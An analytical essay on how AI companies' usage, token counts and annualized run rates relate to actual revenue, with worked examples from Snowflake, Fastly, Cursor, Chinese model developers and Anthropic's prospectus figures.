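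Agents use so many tokens because the model usually rereads the whole record of the task at each step. Suppose that an agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and that each step adds 1,000 to the record, half written by the model and half returned by its tools. It reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 3,000 at the second and 11,000 at the tenth, which makes 65,000 in all. With the 5,000 it writes, the task takes 70,000 tokens. A task of 40 steps takes 880,000, nearly 13 times as many for four times the steps. (Model developers often charge much less for text that the model has already read, so the bill grows more slowly than the count.)

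### Why falling prices separate tokens from revenue

For a company that charges by the token:

Revenue = users × requests per user × tokens per request × price per token

A token count combines the first three terms and omits the fourth, which can change just as quickly. In August 2024 OpenAI said that API usage had doubled since it released GPT-4o mini about five weeks earlier. When Willison asked what had doubled, OpenAI's head of product for the API said it was tokens. But GPT-4o mini was more than 60% cheaper than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model it was meant to replace. If customers had moved all their work from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini and doubled their token use, OpenAI's revenue from them would have fallen by at least a fifth.

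An invented company shows how far the numbers can diverge. Last year its million users each made 100 requests a month, at 1,000 tokens a request and $10 per million tokens. This year it has the same users and the same number of requests, but a tenth of the requests go to the ten-step agent described above. The average request now takes 7,900 tokens (0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 70,000). The table shows the result for two different price cuts:

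| | Last year | This year, price down 80% | This year, price down 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Tokens a month | 100 billion | 790 billion | 790 billion |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 | $1 |
| Run rate | $12 million | $19 million | $9.5 million |

The company could announce almost eightfold growth in tokens in either case, although its run rate would rise by 58% in one and fall by 21% in the other. The run rate would stay the same if the price fell by about 87%. If users paid a fixed monthly subscription instead, revenue wouldn't change, and the company would have to pay for the extra computing itself.

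The average price per token can also rise. A customer who switches from a cheap model to an expensive one may spend more while using fewer tokens, so a drop in the token count doesn't necessarily mean that sales are falling.

### Using the counts alongside revenue

User counts are most helpful for splitting revenue growth into growth in users and growth in revenue per user. ChatGPT's weekly users grew 1.8-fold between March 2025 and February 2026, while OpenAI's run rate nearly quadrupled over about a year, so revenue per weekly user roughly doubled. This is approximate because the run rate also includes sales to developers, whom the user count leaves out. The split matters for forecasts because the two parts have different limits. With 1.2 billion users, ChatGPT could grow at most about sevenfold even if everyone on Earth used it every week. Revenue growth beyond that would have to come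 from more revenue per user.

Usage counts can also show a decline before revenue does. People who have paid for a year in advance may stop using a product months before they decline to renew, and recognized revenue stays level in the meantime. OpenAI's total user count would be too crude to show this, since free users outnumber paying users by about eleven to one. Weekly use among subscribers would be much more informative.

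The best argument for user counts is that revenue leaves out nearly all free use. A historian with only OpenAI's sales figures would miss the billion people who use ChatGPT every week without paying, and so underestimate how far AI had spread. The user count is a better measure of adoption, even though it includes some duplicates.

Treating free users as customers who haven't started paying yet, as Excite in effect did, is riskier. The music seller CDnow had heavy traffic in early 2000, but few of its visitors bought anything, and its shares lost two-thirds of their value within months. Serving free users also costs AI companies more than it cost most of those websites. An extra visitor cost a greeting-card site almost nothing, whereas every ChatGPT reply takes time on expensive chips. More free use can therefore make an AI company's finances worse unless enough of the users eventually subscribe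 or attract advertisers.

Token counts are some evidence of AI capability, because customers would have little reason to pay for 40-step tasks if the models usually failed at them. But a short task done wastefully can use as many tokens as a long one done well. A new model that solves the same problems with half the tokens is an improvement, yet it halves the token count for the same workload.

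## Snowflake and revenue that rises and falls with usage

When a model developer charges by the token, its revenue rises and falls from week to week with its customers' usage. Cloud companies charged for usage long before ChatGPT. One of them, Snowflake, sells software that businesses use to store, search and report on large amounts of data. It has been public since September 2020, so we can check its run rates against several years of accounts.

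Usage-based pricing lets a customer spend much less without canceling anything. Suppose a retailer pays for the computing time behind a sales report that runs every hour. If an employee sets the report to run once a day instead, the cost of the report falls by 96% under the same contract. With a fixed subscription, the retailer would have kept paying the full price until renewal.

### Churn and retention in a group of ten customers

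Suppose that ten customers each paid a company $100,000 last year, or $1 million in all. This year they pay:

| Customers | Each pays | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 that expands its use | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| 4 that stay level | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| 3 that halve their use | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| 2 that leave | $0 | $0 |

Three common measures give very different impressions of this group:

Customer churn = customers lost / customers last year = 2/10 = 20%

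Gross revenue retention = this year's revenue from last year's customers, capping each at what it paid last year / last year's revenue = $650,000/$1,000,000 = 65%

Net revenue retention = this year's revenue from last year's customers / last year's revenue = $1,350,000/$1,000,000 = 135%

Half the customers cut their spending or left, even though net retention was 135%, which investors would usually consider excellent. Without the one customer that expanded, net retention would be 61%. That customer now supplies 59% of the group's revenue, so if it halved its use, the total would fall by 30%. Gross retention shows the losses that this customer's growth offsets in net retention. Customer churn misses the three customers that halved their use, and under usage-based pricing such cuts can matter more than departures.

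### How Snowflake charges

In its first annual report, Snowflake (2021) said it charges for the data a customer stores, the computing time it uses and the data it transfers. Most customers sign a contract for one to four years, commit to a set amount of use at fixed prices and pay annually in advance. The rest pay monthly for what they have used, and they accounted for only 4% of revenue in the year to January 2021.

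If a customer prepays $1 million for a year but uses $600,000 worth, Snowflake recognizes only the $600,000 as revenue. The customer can often carry the unused amount forward, generally by buying more at renewal.

For this reason Snowflake used product revenue as its main measure and didn't present its sales as annual recurring revenue (ARR). Product revenue is the recognized revenue from use of the service, excluding consulting and training. The company called consumption "inherently variable at our customers' discretion" and warned that investors might mistake it for a subscription business. SaaStr's *5 interesting learnings from Snowflake at $600,000,000 in ARR* still credited the company with $850 million of ARR, while noting that 93% of its revenue came from consumption.

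Snowflake's chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, has since presented usage-based pricing as a strength. "We have to show value to make money," he told Herrera (2026), in *Snowflake CEO says monster quarter shows why software firms need new pricing*. He has a point about current sales, since subscription revenue includes payments for licenses that nobody uses, whereas usage revenue measures what customers are consuming now. But customers who pay by usage have committed to less spending next year than subscribers have.

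### Why net revenue retention fell

Snowflake (2022) reported net revenue retention of 178% for January 31, 2022, and Snowflake (2025) reported 126% for January 31, 2025. Customers were still spending more each year, but the increase had shrunk from 78% to 26%.

Part of the fall came from the way Snowflake calculates retention. It takes the customers who used the service in the first month of a two-year period and divides their revenue in the second year by their revenue in the first. Customers who leave stay in the calculation at zero, so losing them lowers the figure. But new customers can inflate it. Suppose one starts at $1,000 a month, adds $1,000 each month until it reaches $12,000, and then stays level. It pays $78,000 in its first year and $144,000 in its second, which gives retention of 185% even though its use didn't grow during the second year. In the third year, its retention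 falls to 100%.

Snowflake had many such customers at first. Its customer count grew 2.5-fold in the year to January 2020 but by only about a third in the year to January 2023. Retention slipped from 180% to 169% during the year to January 2020, and SEC staff asked Snowflake to explain why (SEC, 2020). In 2021 the company predicted that retention would fall as long-standing customers became a larger share of the total. Retention rose to 178% in 2022, interrupting the decline, and Snowflake attributed the rise to its largest customers.

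Making Snowflake's product more efficient also reduced usage, and therefore revenue. On Snowflake's *Q4 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), the finance chief, Mike Scarpelli, described a new scheduling system that let customers run the same number of searches with less computing time. It had cost Snowflake about $2 million of revenue in three weeks. He expected this and other improvements to remove about $160 million of sales over the following year, partly offset by more than $60 million of extra work from customers because the service had become cheaper. He put the net loss at about $97 million, or 5% of forecast product revenue.

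Some customers also cut their bills by keeping data for shorter periods, and some made shorter commitments. In early 2024 Snowflake forecast growth of only 22% for the year ahead, according to MarketBeat's *Snowflake Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. Snowflake cited consumption patterns, new storage prices and a file format that makes it easier for customers to keep data outside Snowflake. Revenue ended up growing by about 30%.

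Snowflake's retention measure is slow to reflect changes like these because it compares two whole years. If a customer pays $10,000 a month for 23 months and then halves its use in the 24th, its retention is still 96%, but a run rate based on the last month has fallen by 50%. It's worth checking for both this lag and the effect of new customers before relying on a very high figure, such as Anthropic's reported retention of about 900%.

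### What Snowflake's run rate predicted

The table below compares Snowflake's run rate, which is its quarterly product revenue multiplied by four, with its sales over the following twelve months. The last column assumes that revenue kept growing at the average quarterly rate of the preceding year. Dollar amounts are in billions.

| Quarter ending | Net revenue retention | Run rate | Actual revenue, next 12 months | Revenue if growth had continued |
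|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 168% | $0.7 | $1.1 | $1.2 |
| January 2022 | 178% | $1.4 | $1.9 | $2.3 |
| January 2023 | 158% | $2.2 | $2.7 | $2.9 |
| January 2025 | 126% | $3.8 | $4.5 | $4.4 |

The run rate was too low as a forecast every time, as the formula for growing companies implies. Even in 2022 and 2023, when retention was falling fast, Snowflake sold at least a fifth more than its run rate. Extrapolating the growth was riskier. The projection from January 2022, when retention was at its highest, was about $340 million too high. If the previous year's customers had increased their spending by another 78%, they alone would have spent about $2.0 billion, more than Snowflake went on to earn from all its customers.

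Snowflake's own forecast in March 2022 was much better, at $1.88 billion to $1.90 billion. Its executives could see daily usage and knew which efficiency improvements were coming. Outsiders with only the run rate and its past growth lacked this information.

Usage can also grow faster than a company expects. Snowflake had forecast product revenue of at most $1.593 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, according to Pulse 2.0's *Snowflake*. Actual product revenue was $1.68 billion, up 45% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Snowflake Raises Fiscal 2027 Product-Revenue Guidance to $6.232 Billion* (2026). Retention had recovered to 129% from a low of 124% in April 2025. But customers' commitments were growing much more slowly than sales. The value of services they had contracted for but not yet used was up 21%, according to 杨 (2026), in *Snowflake 2027财年Q3营收增长43%至17.4亿美元*.

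### Fastly and its largest customer

Fastly runs servers around the world that deliver websites and videos quickly to people nearby, and it charges mostly by traffic. Its largest customer in 2020 was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which the US government was threatening to ban. That summer, ByteDance sent less traffic through Fastly than Fastly had expected.

On October 14, Fastly (2020) lowered its third-quarter revenue forecast from $73.5–75.5 million to $70–71 million. It blamed its largest customer and, to a lesser extent, a few others. It called the result one of "the challenges of a usage-based model" and withdrew its full-year forecast.

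The cut was about 5%, measured from the middle of each range, equivalent to lowering the run rate from $298 million to $282 million. The shares fell by as much as 31% the next day, according to Bloomberg's *Fastly Posts Worst Day on Record After Revenue Warning* (2020), although they were still worth more than seven times their March low. Fastly's revenue for the quarter was 42% higher than a year earlier, but investors had bought the shares expecting years of rapid growth, and they had just learned that one customer could make the forecast wrong for reasons unrelated to Fastly's service.

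Some arithmetic shows why concentration matters so much. If customer i supplies a share sᵢ of revenue, and each customer's spending varies independently by a typical proportion v (its standard deviation), then total revenue typically varies by

v × √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

With 100 equal customers and v = 50%, total revenue varies by 5%. If one customer supplies 30% of revenue and 70 others supply 1% each, it varies by about 16%, almost entirely because of the large customer. The formula understates the risk when customers tend to cut back together, as they might in a recession or when a rival releases a better product.

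### What makes a usage-based run rate last

A run rate is more durable if customers have committed to future spending. In January 2022 Snowflake had $2.6 billion of contracted work still to deliver and expected to recognize 52% of it as revenue within a year. That comes to about $1.35 billion, or 94% of its run rate, which helps explain why its sales held up while customers were economizing. This protection is only partial because customers can delay their use.

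A wide spread of customers also makes a run-rate figure more reliable, as long as they don't all react to the same event. Snowflake's largest customer supplied 17% of its revenue in the year to January 2019 and 11% a year later.

The third protection is the cost of switching. A customer gains by moving to a cheaper rival if

annual spending × proportion saved × years of use > cost of switching

Suppose a rival charges 30% less, and switching costs $150,000 in testing and rewritten software. A customer spending $2 million a year would save $600,000 a year and recover the switching cost in three months. A customer spending $20,000 a year would need 25 years. If switching costs are similar for everyone, the largest customers have the most reason to leave. But big companies often have more software to rewrite and test, which keeps some of them from switching.

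### How readily customers switch AI models

These protections vary across AI model sales. Developers who use a model through an API typically pay for the tokens they use and don't commit to buying more. Large companies negotiate contracts, but these support a run rate only to the extent that they require a minimum spend. Consumer subscriptions are spread over tens of millions of people, so losing any one of them has little effect, but most subscribers can cancel at the end of any month.

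A small survey suggests that many paying users might downgrade or leave if prices rose. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked users what they would do if their price went up by 25%. Of 69 ChatGPT customers, 43.5% said they would keep their plan, 21.7% would choose a cheaper one and 20.3% would move to a competitor, while the rest would stop using AI tools. Answers from 18 Claude customers were similar. People often threaten to leave and then don't, so these figures probably overstate the losses from a real price rise.

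OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to many companies' models and easily switch between them, provides evidence of actual behavior. Between May and September 2025, closed models, which customers can use only on the terms of the company that controls them, handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models, which anyone can download and run. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US AI developers had only 23% of the traffic, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

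The two shares aren't quite comparable, because the first covers all closed models, but that difference alone can't explain such a large shift. The shift hurt revenue less than it appears to. If the rest of the traffic went to open models and prices stayed at their 2025 averages, a 23% share of tokens would still bring in about 70% of spending. The US developers' total usage on OpenRouter also kept rising, so their run rates could keep climbing while customers moved much of their work elsewhere.

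*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, seems to point the other way. It found that a model priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more usage, and concluded that the best-known developers could charge high prices for important work. But the study compares different models, and cheap ones are often weaker, so it is poor evidence of what customers would do if a rival offered the same quality for less.

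OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that large companies with negotiated contracts are absent from its data and that companies with tested systems probably switch more slowly. Among the developers it covers, older models lost usage because applications sent their requests to other models, not because the applications disappeared.

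Surveys give mixed evidence on how easily large companies can change AI suppliers. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by the venture capital firm a16z, reported that 81% of the companies surveyed were using or testing at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year before. The firm also thought that switching costs were rising, and many OpenAI customers had kept older models because they worked well enough. A survey by Zapier, which has an interest in the subject because it sells software for connecting AI tools, found that 89% of US executives believed they could change AI supplier within a month. Yet 58% of those who had tried reported trouble, according to Pipeline's *Zapier Survey Finds Nearly 3 in 4 Enterprises Would Face Disruption*.

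Switching AI models therefore seems easy for many software developers and harder, but still feasible, for large companies. Using several models at once makes gradual switching easier. A company that already pays two AI developers can move half its requests from one to the other without closing either account. Neither AI developer's customer churn would change, but the run rate of the one that lost the requests would fall within weeks.

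## AI startups: early-counted contracts, departing customers and double counting

Unlike Snowflake, startups that build applications on other companies' AI models seldom have years of public accounts to check. Investors therefore judge many of them by annual recurring revenue (ARR), which puts founders under pressure to report high figures. One venture capitalist told Fortune (2025) that founders wanted to be "the company that went from zero to $100 million in X days", to keep up with startups such as Cursor and Cognition. Some of the startups reporting ARR were only months old.

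### Contracts and trials counted as revenue

Contracted ARR is the yearly value of all signed contracts, including those whose service hasn't started. Suppose a startup's customers pay it $10 million a year, and it signs a three-year contract with a hospital group for $1 million in the first year, $3 million in the second and $8 million in the third. Its ARR will be $11 million once the service starts. If the startup counts the contract at its third-year value, it can claim contracted ARR of $18 million before the hospital group has paid anything.

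In April 2026, Scott Stevenson, who founded the legal software company Spellbook, called contracted ARR "a huge scam in AI startups" because some companies were presenting back-loaded contracts as current recurring revenue, according to Les Barclays in *How AI Startups Hallucinate Their Revenue Metrics*. Palazzolo, in *The New Fake Math of AI Startup ARR*, described startups that pitched investors on contracted ARR or even on their "sales pipeline", meaning deals they still hoped to close. The dispute continued in October, when Chang (2026), in *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth*, reported doubts about whether companies clearly separated active business from contracts that had produced no sales.

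These complaints are evidence that people disagree about the definition, but not of how many startups abuse it. Signed contracts are also evidence of future sales, and Snowflake's were a good guide to its next year of sales. Contracted ARR does not measure present sales, but it is useful for forecasting if a company reports it beside ordinary ARR.

Trials are weaker evidence because the customer has promised nothing beyond them. If 20 companies each pay $25,000 for a three-month pilot, the startup takes in $500,000 and can quote a run rate of $2 million. If only five of them continue at the same price, the 20 companies will pay a total of $875,000 over the full year. Before the AI boom, HeadSpin's chief executive allegedly inflated ARR in a similar way, by including uncommitted amounts.

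### One week multiplied by 52

Huxiu's *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？* (2026) describes two better-documented cases of annualizing a short burst of sales, both at Chinese model developers. In August 2026 MiniMax told investors that its ARR had passed $800 million. It had recognized $116.6 million of revenue in the first half of the year, or about $4.5 million a week. After the results call, its managers acknowledged that they had multiplied one August week's revenue by 52. MiniMax must have brought in about $15.4 million that week, so its sales had clearly grown. But every $1 million of one-off revenue in that week would have added $52 million to the reported ARR.

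Zhipu gave investors two run-rate figures. Its August revenue times 12 came to about $1.6 billion, while its revenue from the last week of August times 52 came to more than $2 billion. Daily sales that week were about 28% above the August average. Either sales jumped late in August or the week was unusually good. Steady growth can't explain the gap, because the middle of the week fell only about 12 days after the middle of the month, and growth of about 28% every 12 days would multiply revenue more than a thousandfold in a year.

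The choice of method matters to shareholders. According to Huxiu, the investment bank Jefferies had cut its valuation of API businesses from 50 times ARR to 30. Even at 30 times, the extra $400 million of ARR would support another $12 billion of market value.

### Customers' total payments

A company can also raise its reported revenue by counting sales gross, including money it owes to someone else. Accounting rules allow this when the company is the seller and not an agent for another seller, though it can be hard to tell which it is. The largest AI example involves model developers. When customers buy tokens through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its own share, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives revenue of $100 and OpenAI's gives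 $80.

### How long customers stay

RevenueCat, whose software manages subscriptions for app makers, has compared the share of subscribers that AI apps and other subscription apps keep after a year. The first two rows below show its results, as reported by PPC Land. RevenueCat's later analysis of subscriber loss covered 3,519 AI app configurations and more than 50 million paid subscriptions, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Apps Earn 41% More Per Payer but Churn 30% Faster* (2026).

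The other rows cover software sold mostly to businesses and use gross revenue retention, which excludes increases in spending. For *The AI churn wave*, Poyar and the subscription analytics company ChartMogul used AI to sort 3,500 software companies by the products described on their websites.

| Products | What remains after a year | AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps, monthly plans (RevenueCat) | Subscribers | 6.1% | 9.5% for other apps |
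| Apps, annual plans (RevenueCat) | Subscribers | 21.1% | 30.7% for other apps |
| Products above $250 a month (Poyar) | Gross revenue | 70% | About the same for business software |
| AI-native companies (SuccessCoaching) | Gross revenue | 87% | Lower for the wider market |

AI apps thus keep about a third fewer subscribers than other apps. The figure for monthly plans corresponds to losing about 21% of the remaining subscribers every month, against 18% for other apps. An AI app that takes in $1 million from monthly subscribers in its launch month can quote a run rate of $12 million, but at that rate of loss, those subscribers will pay only about $4.5 million over their first year. Subscribers to a non-AI app would pay about $5.1 million, so a launch month is a poor basis for a run rate for either kind of app.

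Even though AI apps lost paying customers faster, they earned a median of $30.16 from each one in the first year, 41% more than other apps, so the losses don't make them worse businesses overall.

The evidence on business customers is more mixed. Poyar's estimate of 70% retention for expensive AI products, published in Growth Unhinged alongside net revenue retention of 85%, is itself annualized from the average of the last three months. Losing 2.9% of revenue a month gives 70%, while losing 4% would give 61%, so a few bad weeks can change the result considerably.

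SuccessCoaching found that AI-native companies kept 87% of revenue, more than the wider market, but it sampled only 52 of them and called the result directional. Benchmarkit, a firm that surveys software companies, put median revenue retention for business software at 84% in 2025, down from 88%, according to The SaaS CFO's *Your 88% GRR Benchmark Is Gone. The New Median Is 84%*. Ambassador gives its sample as 342 companies, some of them AI-native. Poyar's 70% for ordinary business software is 14 points lower than Benchmarkit's median. These surveys disagree too much about ordinary software to show whether AI products lose business customers faster. They suggest that price and type of customer matter more than whether a product uses AI.

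The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, argues that investors should measure retention from the third month, after the hobbyists have left. This is reasonable for judging whether a product is useful. Suppose 100 people subscribe, 60 remain after three months and 54 after twelve. Retention is 90% measured from the third month and 54% measured from the start. But a run rate quoted in the first month includes payments from the 40 who will leave by the third month. A company that excludes those customers from its retention figure should also exclude their payments from its run rate.

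Customers with annual contracts can't easily leave until renewal, so a young company may have almost no churn for its first year. According to Palazzolo's *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting*, many large customers were renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers in the fall of 2026.

### Cursor's $2 billion

The run rate of Cursor, a tool that helps programmers write and edit code, omits important figures. Its developer, Anysphere, announced annualized revenue of more than $500 million in June 2025 and more than $1 billion that November. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) listed Cursor at $2 billion in May 2026, about four times the June 2025 figure. Dubach rated the evidence for such private-company figures below regulatory filings and the dollar amounts that executives of public companies give on earnings calls.

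Much of this money passed through Cursor to model developers. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* estimates that about $60 of every $100 a customer pays Cursor goes to Anthropic or OpenAI for tokens. If that held for the whole $2 billion, model developers would receive $1.2 billion and Cursor would keep $800 million for staff and other costs. The $60 is a round estimate and doesn't come from Cursor's accounts. If it is roughly right, a 25% rise in Cursor's token spending, with no change in its prices, would cut what it keeps of each $100 from $40 to $25. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, and can do so without paying another developer's markup.

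How long Cursor's customers stay matters even more. If Cursor had the 85% net retention of the expensive AI products Poyar examined, existing customers would pay $1.7 billion next year, and it would need $300 million from new ones to keep its revenue level. If it kept only 21.1% of its revenue, matching the share of annual subscribers that AI apps keep, it would need almost $1.6 billion from new customers. Cursor sells to both companies and individual programmers, so the amount it would need is probably somewhere in between, but that range is too wide for a forecast.

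### How one payment becomes several

Cursor's payments to its suppliers also cause trouble for anyone adding up the AI industry's revenue. Suppose that a user pays $100 to a coding tool:

1. The coding tool reports $100 of AI revenue. It pays a model developer $70 for tokens.
2. The model developer reports $70 of AI revenue. It pays a cloud company $35 to run the model.
3. The cloud company reports $35 of AI revenue.

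| Company | Reported revenue | Payment to the next company | Amount kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tool | $100 | $70 | $30 |
| Model developer | $70 | $35 | $35 |
| Cloud company | $35 | | $35 |
| Total | $205 | | $100 |

Each company has reported its revenue correctly. The error is adding the three figures and treating the $205 total as what the user spent. Counting only what each company keeps gives $100, the amount the user paid.

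The raw sum can also change when demand doesn't. If the user switches to a coding tool that the model developer sells directly, still for $100, and the developer pays the cloud company $35, reported AI revenue falls from $205 to $135. Conversely, a new layer of resellers would make the industry seem to grow even if users bought no more than before.

### Exponential View's estimate

The research firm Exponential View tried to remove this double counting from revenue figures for the whole generative AI industry outside China. It collected revenue estimates for about 1,000 companies from filings, executives' statements, press reports and cloud companies' disclosures. To estimate how much of its revenue each company paid to suppliers, it built financial models of the main AI developers and of the AI businesses inside Microsoft, Google and Amazon. In an example described by Business Engineer,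 $100 paid to Cursor produces $190 of reported revenue, which the researchers reduce to $100 by counting $40 for Cursor, $30 for the model developer and $30 for the cloud company.

The result was $110 billion in revenue for the year to June 2026. Annualizing June alone gave $175 billion, Exponential View's founder, Azeem Azhar, said in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*. The two figures are consistent if revenue was growing steadily by a factor of about 2.75 a year.

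Readers can easily confuse them, though. A post on a forum for investment professionals, CFA UK's *The State of the AI Economy*, described $110 billion as revenue for 2025 and $175 billion as the expected total for 2026, implying growth of only 59%. On a steady growth curve, revenue would be about $70 billion for calendar 2025 and about $190 billion for 2026. The post's 2026 figure was close to this estimate, but its 2025 figure was far too high, so it badly understated growth.

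The estimate depends on payments that most companies don't disclose. If researchers thought the coding tool in the example paid the developer $80 when it paid $70, they would subtract $10 too much and arrive at $90 instead of $100. Azhar's team checked its totals against companies' chips and electricity capacity, and against revenue figures that leaked later. Its earlier expectations for June 2026 had turned out too low, mainly because Anthropic grew so fast. Azhar, who also invests in startups, acknowledged that the work was not an audit. The researchers published on June 25, according to Bloomberg News' *AI sales start to justify data-center spending boom, report says* (2026), so they must have estimated the end of the month they annualized.

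The $175 billion also includes money that doesn't come from users. It leaves out chip sales but counts what developers pay cloud companies to train new models, which developers can fund with investors' money. These training payments may be large. Cloud and other hosting companies kept 82% of the deduplicated revenue in early 2026, compared with only 30% of a payment to Cursor in the example above. Training and companies' direct purchases of computing probably account for much of the difference.

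Removing overlap doesn't remove money that goes in a circle, either. If a cloud company invests $1 billion in a developer, which spends it on that company's computers, the $1 billion still appears once in the total. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, called many payments within the industry "very funny money". (DeLong gives the total for the first quarter of 2026 as $30 billion, while Bloomberg News gives $25 billion. The lower figure probably covers only the hosting companies, since 82% of $30 billion is about $25 billion.)

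Dubach's count for May 2026 was much lower, at $63 billion to $73 billion. It includes Chinese companies, but only counts figures supported by filings or executives' statements on earnings calls, which excludes OpenAI's and Anthropic's run rates. Adding those and other less certain figures raised the range to $100 billion to $135 billion. The wider count used $19 billion for Anthropic and $25 billion for OpenAI, or $44 billion together, although their combined run rate had reportedly reached about $55 billion by the end of March. In a market growing this fast, using figures a few months old can change the total as much as the choice of method. Dubach also assumed a $7 billion overlap between Anthropic and its cloud partners, because the companies had not disclosed the actual amount.

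### Whether fast growth and early losses are normal

Defenders of AI startups point out that companies in young markets often grow very fast and lose money at first. Fast growth is common among the best small companies. The website The State of AI cites an estimate by SaaStr, a publisher for software founders, that AI-native companies go from $1 million to $100 million of ARR in 8 to 11 quarters. The fastest 25% of earlier software companies took 19 or 20 quarters. The State of AI also reports that, in a survey by the investment firm ICONIQ, a company with $1 million to $10 million of ARR had to grow 515% a year to reach the top 25%. A sixfold increase in a year at that size is therefore no reason to suspect the accounts.

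But these benchmarks use ARR, which startups largely define for themselves. If companies count contracts earlier, the benchmarks rise, and other founders have more reason to do the same.

It is extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion of revenue to grow by over 100% a year, according to You and Bye. Cursor was past that size and had quadrupled. Its growth may have been entirely real, but it was so unusual that the history of other startups is a poor guide to what happens next.

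Early losses are harder to judge. MiniMax's adjusted net loss in the first half of 2026 was $293 million, about two and a half times its revenue. Such spending makes sense if the customers it wins eventually repay it, which depends on margins and churn. Suppose a startup spends $60 to win a customer who pays $20 a month, of which it keeps $6 after paying for tokens and computing. If 21% of customers leave each month, as with AI apps on monthly plans, the average customer stays for about five months and contributes $29 after those costs. The startup loses $31 on each customer, so growing faster increases its losses. If it instead keeps 70% of its customers each year, the average customer stays for almost three years and contributes about $200, which makes the early loss a good investment.

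Both startups could report the same run rate and the same loss in their first year. Falling computing costs could rescue the first one, but only if competitors didn't force it to pass the savings on to customers. Even if computing became free and it still charged $20 a month, it would earn only about $96 from each customer, less than half what the second startup earns today.

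## Anthropic's announced run rates checked against its prospectus

Most AI startups that quote ARR never publish accounts, but Anthropic now has. For more than a year it had announced run rates, often while raising money, and outsiders had little to check them against. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) could list only the company's own announcements. The S-1 of October 26, 2026, and its amendments gave recognized revenue by quarter, so those run rates can now be tested.

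### How Anthropic calculates the figure

Anthropic's definition adds two parts, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*:

Run rate = usage charges for the past 28 days × 13 + monthly subscription charges × 12

An unnamed source gave Reuters Breakingviews the same formula in May, in the passage Willison quoted, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have changed its method before selling shares.

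According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, usage made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions made up 21%. If the split was the same in October, the $81 billion run rate that Anthropic reported for October 31 came from about $4.9 billion of usage revenue over 28 days (× 13 = $64 billion) and $1.4 billion of monthly subscription revenue (× 12 = $17 billion).

The usage part of the run rate can jump. In May 2026 an AI consultant told Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude (relayed in Willison 2026). The account is anonymous and second-hand, but if all that spending fell within one 28-day window, it would have added $6.5 billion to the run rate, about a seventh of the $47 billion that Anthropic announced that month.

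Anthropic warned that the figure comes from internal data that nobody outside the company has verified, and that it is neither GAAP revenue nor a forecast (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). It also warned that the figure can swing with holidays and can include payments from customers later found to have broken its rules. Anthropic estimated that these customers supplied 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At that share, they would account for $4 billion to $6 billion of the October run rate. Anthropic's financial accounts also include this money, so it doesn't make the run rate wrong, but the company would lose some of it by enforcing its terms.

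### The announcements from 2025 to October 2026

The first two figures below come from Anthropic (2025), and Willison (2026) collected the company's statements for the end of 2025 and for April. Anthropic (2026) announced the May figure, and Sacra gives the July figure. The growth rates are approximate because they treat the August and July figures as month-end and the May figure as mid-month.

| Date | Run rate | Growth per month since the previous figure |
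|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $1 billion | |
| August 2025 | over $5 billion | 22% |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | 16% |
| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion | 37% |
| April 6, 2026 | over $30 billion | 55% |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion | 42% |
| July 2026 | about $65 billion | 14% |
| October 31, 2026 | about $81 billion | 8% |

Growth this uneven is easy to misreport. According to InterCapital (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC that the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026 alone. But the run rate roughly tripled in that quarter. Tripling every quarter for a year would give 81-fold growth, so Amodei was probably annualizing the quarter's growth.

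### Comparison with quarterly revenue

A run rate and a quarter's recognized revenue cover different periods, but multiplying the quarter's revenue by four gives the average annualized pace for that quarter. If sales grow steadily, that average should be close to the run rate in the middle of the quarter.

The revenue figures for 2026 and for the third quarter of 2025 come from Sacra and from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue for the last quarter of 2025 is the full-year figure ($4.585 billion) minus the figure for the first nine months ($2.545 billion). *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts quarterly revenue at $197 million seven quarters before the latest one, which is the last quarter of 2024.

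| Quarter | Recognized revenue | Multiplied by four | Announced run rate nearest mid-quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | $0.197 billion | $0.8 billion | about $1 billion (start of 2025) |
| Q3 2025 | $1.382 billion | $5.5 billion | over $5 billion (August) |
| Q4 2025 | $2.040 billion | $8.2 billion | about $9 billion (end of year) |
| Q1 2026 | $4.731 billion | $18.9 billion | $14 billion (February 12) |
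| Q2 2026 | $11.555 billion | $46.2 billion | over $47 billion (May) |
| Q3 2026 | $16.956 billion | $67.8 billion | about $65 billion (July) |

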